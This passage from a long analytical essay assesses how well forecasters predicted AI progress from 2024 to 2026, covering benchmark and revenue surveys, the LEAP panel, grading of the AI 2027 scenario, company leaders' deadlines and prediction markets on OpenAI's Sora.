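| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
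| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The two later starting values are scores that OpenAI reported for o3, which it announced halfway through the survey.

The RE-Bench and FrontierMath medians look almost perfect, but luck played a part in both. The RE-Bench outcome is the score of one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. On FrontierMath, the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors happened to cancel in the combined median. The later group had started from OpenAI's figure of 24%, which was generous. It came from OpenAI's own testing, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's numbers, and Epoch AI's highest score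 for o3 was 18.7%.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and each question received between 111 and 149 valid ones. On average across the seven questions, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, so the respondents who gave them were not very overconfident overall. On revenue, however, more than 40% of the intervals missed. The share of intervals counted as containing the OSWorld outcome may be a little high, because Epoch AI later raised that outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%.

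On the benchmarks, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was well within chance. Among well-known forecasters, Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413 respondents and Peter Wildeford came 14th. Three staff members of AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, came 10th, 16th and 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than there was. These are only the staff who agreed to be named. Their colleague Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

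### Why some benchmark forecasts missed

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two common mistakes. Some people said the tasks were hard but didn't look at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because being good at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

The organisers had also given respondents an outdated starting point. They listed the best score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues say they didn't know about that result while the survey was running. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which would have given 72% if they had started from 45%, so the wrong starting point could account for half of the miss.

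The OSWorld miss also has a technical explanation. A model can do many of the tasks without the graphical interface, but people with low forecasts tended to think that the tasks required understanding what was on the screen, which language models were bad at. The benchmark's maintainers also revised most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live web pages, so a score from December 2025 isn't strictly comparable with one from the year before.

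SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents argued that companies were training their models for this kind of task and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and isn't sure why they failed. Faulty problems probably don't explain it, because only an estimated 5 to 10% of the problems have errors, and 87% had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI tested, though no single model had solved that many.

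When asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise, the median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (the ability to act without human control) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The 30% forecast accounted for most of the error. Under OpenAI's rules, a model could reach the higher rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents doubted that AI would manage the first, and as far as Epoch AI knows they were right. But they underestimated how much AI could help novices, which was enough to make their forecast too low.

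### The revenue miss

The combined revenue of the three companies grew much faster than respondents expected, but part of the error came from a starting figure in the question that was too low. The organisers gave $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, by far the largest of the three. By the end of that year OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, so the total was at least $6.4 billion.

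The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure in the survey. The true growth, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, was about 4.8 times. The miss can be split into two factors:

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.9

The outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the miss. With the right starting figure and the same expected growth, the median forecast would have been about $22 billion. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth. It notes that many respondents wrote of revenue doubling or tripling each year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

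Careful respondents could have corrected for the old figure, because the organisers had printed its date. OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, which is growth of about 3.4 times a year. Extending that trend over the sixteen months from August 2024 to December 2025, rather than over twelve, gives about $18 billion for OpenAI alone. The survey materials also mentioned OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. A growing company's annualized figure at the end of the year is higher than its total for the year. A forecast of $16 billion for all three companies therefore left little for Anthropic, whose revenue had grown about tenfold in fifteen months.

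Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and two the full-year total. The other 22 didn't make clear which they meant.

Forecasters overestimated public concern, by contrast. The median respondent expected the share naming AI to rise to 2%, about the same as the share naming crime or education in April 2025. It ended the year at about 0.6%. Some of those who forecast more than 5% thought that job losses and worries about AI safety would alarm the public. Many others probably picked a small round number, as Epoch AI suspects. Forecasts of 1% or 2% seem small, but the starting value was below 0.5%. Gallup's question is a poor measure of worry about AI, because people can be worried about AI and still name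 inflation or immigration first. This was the only one of the seven questions on which a forecast of no change would have beaten the median.

### Early results for 2026

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps the people who use it. It closed on 25 January 2026, and final scores won't be available until the year ends. Some earlier evidence comes from LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), which started in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public receive new questions every month. Most questions are about 2030 or later, but a few are about the end of 2026.

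Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked what the best AI score would be on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was more than double the forecast for 2026 and already matched the forecast for 2030.

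The miss looks smaller when counted in problems because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set contained only fifteen. The experts' 14% is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. A few lucky answers can raise the score a lot on a benchmark this small, so a good forecast would have had a wide interval.

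LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 included a question about the time horizons of AI models. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

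Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The public's forecast was already too low, and the other two could be right only if the record rose by less than half an hour in the remaining seven months. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of the horizon at 50% success had also seemed clearly too conservative by early March, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

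Some percentages in surveys like this are not probabilities. In its first months, LEAP asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could be certain both that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario and that those people would be wrong. The institute corrected its wording after readers complained.

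### What a handful of questions can show

Epoch AI concludes that respondents to the 2025 survey were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on AI's real-world effects. It suggests the real-world questions were harder because there was less good data to extrapolate from. That is probably part of the explanation, but the contrast also depends on how one measures error. Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue has no such limit. On Cybench, respondents expected AI to leave 38% of the tasks unsolved, and it left 18%. Counting unsolved tasks, they were wrong by a factor of about two, as they were on revenue. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were good by any measure.

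The survey's results may not hold for forecasters in general. People who follow an AI newsletter and volunteer for a long survey are likely to know more about AI than most, and these respondents also expected unusually fast progress. Even they underestimated revenue by half, so a more typical group would probably have missed by more, but nobody asked such a group the same questions. Every question was optional, so the medians don't all come from the same people. The RE-Bench question got 380 answers, and the last two questions got 317 each. The explanations for the misses come from an even smaller and keener group. For revenue, about a tenth of those who answered the question gave one.

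A larger sample would not have solved the main problem, which is that there were only seven numerical outcomes. Hundreds of people forecast each of them, but they had read the same news and seen the same starting values, and a single surprise could make most of them wrong together. The outcomes are also correlated, as they were in Steinhardt's contest. If n forecast errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then their average is only as reliable as the average of

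n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With seven questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.75, so the whole survey would carry less information than two unrelated questions. The 0.5 is only an illustration. The true figure may well be lower, because respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified and public concern in the same year that they underestimated revenue.

The persuasion tournament has the same weakness, because three of its four headline AI results are scores on language benchmarks, which a single new model can raise together. More respondents would make the median forecasts steadier, but the outcomes would be no more independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Several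 years of such tournaments would cover both slow and fast periods, and could show whether the groups that did well in a fast year were skilled or just optimistic.

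## Have forecasters expected too little or too much?

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated both what AI can do and what AI companies earn. A smaller group, mostly company leaders and people who think AI will transform the world within a few years, has expected things to happen too soon. Most forecasts of public attention to AI were too high.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed eighteen months of forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Much of his comparison used LEAP, where he and the first three groups had answered the same questions. He judged company leaders by what they had said would happen.

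Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts came closer but were still too low, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders expected in six months arrived in six to eighteen. (Eighteen months is three times six, so "a little" seems generous for the slower cases.)

In August 2025 Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion by July.

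The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, so it was a surprise of 3.8 bits for him.

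Year-ahead scores can hide large errors in timing. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved during 2025, and he scored badly though he was only about nine months too early. A researcher who expected the solution in 2054 would have given 2025 a chance near zero and scored almost perfectly, despite being 28 years too late.

Superforecasters did worse than experts, probably because starting from base rates makes forecasts too low in a field that is speeding up. That method works well for wars and elections, and most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd made a milder version of this mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend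 and the new one, and the new one continued.

The timing of Todd's review also favours his conclusion. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July, but nobody can be sure it is too high until 31 December. Todd admits that his own median for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high, but in October the question was still open. Any review before the deadline will therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too low. The final tally may be less one-sided, though the FrontierMath forecasts will still be too low, because a record of 94% can't fall back to 32%.

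### The 2016 survey and its repeat

An older survey shows the same problem more clearly. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. In 2023 Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and they were exactly right about the essay. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% intervals, which was beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. They had been 90% sure that AI would have done this by then.

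Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and a mostly new group of experts. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later. But every median date in the second survey was 2024 or after, so no milestone could have been late by 2023, which makes the count much weaker evidence than it looks.

Eight of the nine milestones came so early that the experts had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then, which is better evidence. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, the experts didn't expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though an AI had beaten one of its champions in 2019. ChatGPT reached another five milestones about three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

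Alexander suspects that the good result of 2016 owed a lot to luck. Experts seem to give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about five years" for a task of medium difficulty, whenever they are asked. If they all did this, their dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. If they had specific dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved. The median date moved by three years. On this account, a forecaster can be right in one survey and badly wrong in the next while reasoning the same way.

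The experts' answers also depended on how Grace worded the question. In 2016 they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median date was 2138. Because a change of wording can move the answer by 77 years, an error of a few years in either direction is weak evidence of bias.

### How fast has AI moved compared with *AI 2027*?

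The best-documented forecast on the optimistic side is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its creators graded it in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

To get this figure, they first work out a multiplier for each quantity. A multiplier of 1 means that the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. In terms of time, this is roughly

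pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time the world took to reach it

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, its valuation reached $500 billion between two and three months later, in June 2025. In reality, this took about six months, until October 2025. Lifland later put the actual pace at 44% of the scenario's.

The overall result depends on how the multipliers are combined. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by subject and combined the groups so that computing power would not dominate. This gave a lower figure for their own forecasts, between 58 and 66%.

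Some multipliers are less reliable than they look. METR's time horizon at 80% success was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the forecasters' original graph, which contained an error and had a steeper curve.

The lowest multiplier, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the group had since decided it had overestimated this speed-up at the scenario's starting date. The speed-up has grown at about the expected rate since then, but the lower starting level reduces the multiplier. Second Thoughts considers this the most important part of the forecast, because everything dramatic in *AI 2027* follows from AI accelerating its own development. If that is right, an average that weights it the same as company valuations makes the forecast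 look more accurate than it should.

By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70 to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged. Progress may have sped up, but part of the change comes from dropping old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks. One of those predictions was clearly too high. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached 74.5%.

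Events that span twelve months in the *AI 2027* scenario take about eighteen and a half months at 65% of its pace, and sixteen at 75%. Somebody who used the scenario for year-ahead forecasts would therefore have been four to six months early on average, which is enough to get most yes/no questions with a deadline wrong. Many cautious forecasters made larger errors in the other direction. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, more than four years after his forecast, but they nearly got there in thirteen months, over four times the pace he expected.

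Todd also points out that *AI 2027* described the single course of events its creators thought most likely. Their median dates were later, because they thought long delays more plausible than equally large accelerations. They should therefore have expected events to move somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

The scenario's story is harder to grade than its numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of it to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents for everyday chores would impress people in 2025 but struggle to find regular users. They admit that some of it was already true when they published. They predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but its lead turned out to be more like zero to two months. The section for mid-2026 was less accurate, as it predicted that China would merge its AI companies into a single national effort, and there is no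 sign that this has happened.

### Deadlines that company leaders set

According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* event on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the first part after seven months. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, so Redwood Research charitably took the prediction to be about Anthropic's own. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared software, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting throwaway scripts could bring the company-wide share close to 90%, but few people would understand the claim that way. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction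 was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research read Amodei's words as a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives the miss a modest penalty of 1.5 bits. Redwood guessed that Anthropic would need nine to fifteen months. In January 2026, between ten and eleven months after the prediction, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, put the share of code written by AI across the company at "pretty much 100%". If Cherny was right, Amodei missed his first deadline by several months at most, and his bolder twelve-month prediction came true at Anthropic with weeks to spare. But Cherny was commenting on social media about his own product, and Amodei's prediction looks much worse if it was about all professional programmers.

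Elon Musk's best-known deadline is harder to check. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him guessing in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Musk placed the event about twenty months away in his first prediction and eleven to twenty-three months away in his second.

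In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks Musk's original claim as mostly false but says it is difficult to evaluate, because AI systems are far better at some things than at others. Musk never specified a test, and whether a machine that solves a Millennium Prize problem but can't plan a wedding is smarter than any human depends on the test used.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is impressive for a forecast of a decade of progress, but an error of that size is enough to make a year-ahead forecast wrong.

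### Cotra's two gradings

Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the top scorers in the AI Digest survey, made both kinds of error in her forecasts for 2025. She reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she guessed too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and somewhat too high on public attention. But she predicted combined revenue of about $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, little more than half the true figure. She notes that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI is in practice. Part of her revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, as it did in the survey as a whole.

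Her median forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so this median will probably be too low again, though the result could easily fall inside her range.

For 2026, Cotra also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In August, Planned Obsolescence published her assessment of all ten tasks, made with a lot of help from two AI models.

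| Area | Task given 80% | August status | Task given 20% | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not done, on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, possible |
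| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent original text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Several AI systems had perfect scores at the July Olympiad, and in June one of Anthropic's models finished a Pokémon game in about fifty hours. AI also seems able to handle each part of a birthday party, from the invitations to the cake, but Cotra found no record of an AI doing all of it. She can't tell whether AI is unable to do it or nobody has bothered to set it up.

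Cotra estimates that milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than she predicted in January, with mathematics furthest ahead. The ten tasks alone are weak evidence for that. Her probabilities for them add up to five expected successes by the end of the year. If AI manages all five easier tasks, the mathematics paper and the festival film, the total will be seven. Even if her probabilities were exactly right, seven or more successes would happen about 11% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent.

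Her Brier score wouldn't show the error either. With seven successes of that kind, eight forecasts score 0.04 each and two score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. The average is also 0.16 if exactly four easier tasks and one harder task succeed, as she expected. Judging whether a forecaster tends to expect too much or too little requires looking at the direction of the errors as well as their size.

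Cotra also notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI. That could make progress on her list look faster than progress in general.

### Ability, revenue and effects

Forecasters have guessed too low on some quantities and too high on others, sometimes in the same list of predictions. It helps to separate what AI can do from how much people pay for it, how widely they use it, what it changes at work, and how much the public notices.

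| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in mathematics | Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| Ability in coding | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| Revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion for two companies by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Adoption | Most of LEAP: AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too low |
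| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect by now | No large effect as of October 2026 | About right |
| Public attention | AI Digest median: 2% name technology as the top problem at the end of 2025 | About 0.6% | Too high |

Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

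One explanation for the pattern is that AI's effects depend on more than its abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. Cotra's list fits this well. AI completed the mathematics tasks early but is still far from managing the wedding, which depends on caterers, guests and a good deal of judgment.

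Anthropic's own code shows that how much AI is used can be a poor measure of its effect. Redwood Research expected that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's share of the code but then assumed a tenfold gain in productivity would have greatly overestimated the gain.

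Lifland reasonably objected on the blog Second Thoughts that stories about companies struggling to use AI deserve little weight next to the growth of revenue, which suggests that many businesses are putting AI to use quickly. The blog's reply was that the two companies' revenue, then about $60 billion, was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily low for what the benchmark scores imply it can do. Both points can be right, since revenue grew faster than most people expected but still doesn't show that AI has changed the economy as much as its abilities would suggest.

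*AI 2027*'s creators call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest predictive error, but the error may be partly one of measurement. The survey they chose shows no change, while AI seems to them far more prominent than it was a year ago, so they wonder whether they picked the wrong survey.

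## What about Sora could have been predicted, and what could not?

In January 2024 journalists correctly predicted that video would be generative AI's next big product, and one article named OpenAI as a likely maker. They did not foresee how long or convincing the clips would be when OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February. Sora surprised people twice more, when its app quickly reached the top of the App Store in autumn 2025 and when OpenAI announced the app's closure less than six months after launch. Nobody seems to have published a probability for either event beforehand.

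### The preview

The first text-to-video systems, from Meta, Google and the start-up Runway, appeared in late 2022, little more than a year before OpenAI showed Sora. MIT Technology Review's *What's next for generative video* (2024) describes them as a neat trick with grainy results.

Video generators improved quickly in 2023. On 4 January 2024, MIT Technology Review predicted that video would be the second wave of generative AI, after still images. It noted that Runway was releasing new versions every few months, though the latest, Gen-2, still made clips only a few seconds long. A week later, *Robots learn, chatbots visualize* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, made a more specific forecast, naming OpenAI, Google, Meta and Runway as likely to release video generators that year. All four already had prototypes.

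The most detailed account of AI video just before Sora is *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year, and What to Expect*, by Moore (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Moore had counted 21 public products by 31 January, most of which made clips of three to four seconds. Fifteen days later OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute, fifteen to twenty times as long, or about four doublings. A forecaster who expected clip length to double every year would have predicted minute-long clips in early 2028.

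Quality is harder to compare, because people disagreed about how good AI video was to begin with. MIT Technology Review's writer thought Gen-2's best clips weren't far off what Pixar might put out. Moore thought AI was still far from making a Pixar-level short film from a prompt. Both could be right, because a model might make a good four-second clip without being able to make a whole short film.

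According to Moore, the main problem was coherence. A person might walk down a street in the first half of a clip and melt into the ground in the second, so many companies capped the length of their videos. The length of Sora's videos was therefore also a sign of quality. But OpenAI had picked the clips it showed, and it admitted that Sora struggled with physics and sometimes confused left and right.

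Some of the technology behind Sora was already public. Video generators of the time used diffusion. Bill Peebles, one of Sora's developers, explains the method in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. Engineers add a lot of noise to a video and train a neural network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new video is left. Moore's open questions included whether diffusion would work well for video. Some people thought that enough good data would teach a model how objects look from different angles, while others were convinced it would need a separate 3D engine.

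Sora used a diffusion transformer, which removes the noise with the type of network that powers language models. Peebles and Saining Xie had published this design in December 2022, fourteen months before the preview. Somebody who knew their paper could have guessed that more data and computing power would improve video much as they had improved text. But they couldn't have worked out from the paper when a company would try the design on this scale, and some prominent experts were sceptical. A few days before the preview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people did not know how to make video of this kind.

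Forecasts of how much people would use AI video were vaguer. Germanidis, Runway's technology chief, predicted in *New Tools to Tell New Stories* that by the end of 2024 a "nontrivial percentage" of video on the internet would use such models "in some capacity". Germanidis presumably knew the market well, but nobody can score the forecast because both phrases are too vague.

### How much did the preview change people's minds?

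One measure is Manifold's market on whether AI will be able to make a whole film from a single prompt by early 2028. Its price rose from about 30% to about 40% after the preview. The film has to be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, and the market's example is a two-hour crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars.

A Bayes factor measures how strong a piece of evidence is. The factor this rise implies is the odds after the news divided by the odds before it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

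Bayes factor = (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.667 / 0.429 ≈ 1.56

Traders behaved as if a preview like Sora's was 1.56 times as likely in a world where AI can make such a film by early 2028 as in a world where it can't. For example, they might have given the preview a 50% chance in the first world and a 32% chance in the second. A ratio of 1.56 is weak evidence, since raising a forecast from 30% to 90% would take a ratio of 21.

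A very surprising release can still be weak evidence about what comes next. Sora's minute-long clips were a big step, but a film also needs a plot and characters who stay consistent for two hours, and traders on both sides probably expected better clips well before 2028.

The factor of 1.56 is approximate because it is calculated from approximate prices. If the true prices were 32% and 38%, the factor would be 1.3, and if they were 28% and 42%, it would be 1.9. Astral Codex Ten noted that the price had fallen between late 2023 and early 2024 for no obvious reason. Some of the rise may have been a recovery from that dip.

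The price later fell to 38% in May 2025 and 26% in April 2026, lower than before OpenAI announced Sora. It fell partly because AI companies had less than two years left.

Traders on a much smaller play-money market were far too confident. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* had only 66 traders, and its price stood at 93% when Sora's clips were already out. A YES required several five-second clips, which could be cherry-picked, of an animal doing more than standing or walking. They had to be realistic enough that fewer than one in ten casual viewers would suspect a fake.

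The market's creator commented at the time that none of those clips met the standard and that 93% was too high. In one clip, snow hid the golden retriever puppies, and they weren't moving enough. The best candidate showed a dalmatian, but it was only walking, and it passed through some window blinds. By December the price had fallen to 48%, and the market resolved NO on the last day of the year. A 93% forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of 3.8 bits. The 93% price looks like an overreaction to the preview, though traders may have been too confident before it.

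The result also depended on a strict judge. The creator, who had promised not to trade because the criteria were partly subjective, then ran the same question for 2025. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* also resolved NO, even though traders submitted dozens of clips, many made with Sora. The creator rejected a whale's jump because it lasted less than five seconds and an obstacle course because the dog's legs went through solid objects. A snake in a desert came closest, but its movement was too short, slow and simple. The creator judged the clips by eye and treated the test with casual viewers as a rough guide. A real panel of viewers might well have said yes for 2025.

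### When would the public get it?

OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December 2024, almost ten months after previewing it. The company's statements had been a fairly good guide to the date. In March, its technology chief Mira Murati told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would come out "definitely this year" and possibly in "a few months", as 9to5Google (2024) reported. Sora did come out that year, with about three weeks left, but the release took nearly nine months from her statement rather than a few.

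Murati also explained what was holding Sora back. Hetzner (2024), in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*, reports that it was still "much, much more expensive" to run than OpenAI's image generator. Murati also said that OpenAI would not release anything if it wasn't confident about the effect on elections. If Sora was coming in 2024, but OpenAI was nervous about the American election on 5 November, the last eight weeks of the year were the likeliest time. Sora arrived near the middle of them. (This is easier to see now than it was in March.)

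Moore had also described how big technology companies were publishing impressive demo videos without saying when anyone could use the models, because legal, safety and copyright worries slowed them down. Sora's delay fits this pattern. By September, The Ankler, an entertainment business publication, was asking where Sora was.

Metaculus also had a question about the release date, but its forecasts are hard to check. The question opened in April 2024 and was due to close on 29 December 2025, more than a year after the release. One version of Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) gives the combined median of twenty forecasters as 16 July 2025, seven months too late, but that median is undated and may be from before or after the release.

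Other copies of the same question are certainly too late to use, because they date from after Sora's release in December 2024. The Metaculus median was 11 July 2025 in the July 2025 copy, and by October it had moved past 30 December 2025. Anyone who mistook one of these dates for a forecast made before the release would attribute to the forecasters an error of seven months, or of more than a year, that they may never have made.

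Polymarket's traders bet real money on whether Sora would come out before May, in June, or at any time in 2024. Accrue, a site that lists prediction markets, gives final prices of 0%, 0% and 100%, but these only record what happened. Even a high price for 2024 just before the release would have taken no foresight, because Engadget's *OpenAI may launch Sora, its text-to-video model, very soon* had reported a few days earlier that Sora was likely to be among twelve days of OpenAI announcements.

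The exact wording of a question about the release could also have changed the answer. Polymarket's rules, which Struct reproduces, counted an open waiting list as a public release but not a closed test. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the product was a new, faster version of the model and made clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length in the preview. Subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area couldn't use it. A forecast that OpenAI would release a video generator in 2024 was right, unless it also specified minute-long clips.

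Clip length has remained hard to predict, and a forecaster who took the Sora preview as the start of a steady climb would have been badly wrong. Tianwei Yin, who helped develop the video generator CausVid, said in Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* that systems would efficiently reach five minutes by the following year and could reach an hour not long after. Yet one of the best generators of 2026, Google's Omni Flash, makes clips of 4 to 12 seconds. A hobbyist who used AI to make a feature-length film that year had to join many short clips, and discarded about seven seconds of footage for every second kept.

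### The app

After the preview, most forecasts about Sora were about what the model would be able to do. Astral Codex Ten featured a Manifold market on what would be true of Sora at the end of 2025. The prices below appear to come from that market, shortly before and after the public release.

| Statement | November 2024 | Mid-December 2024 | Outcome |
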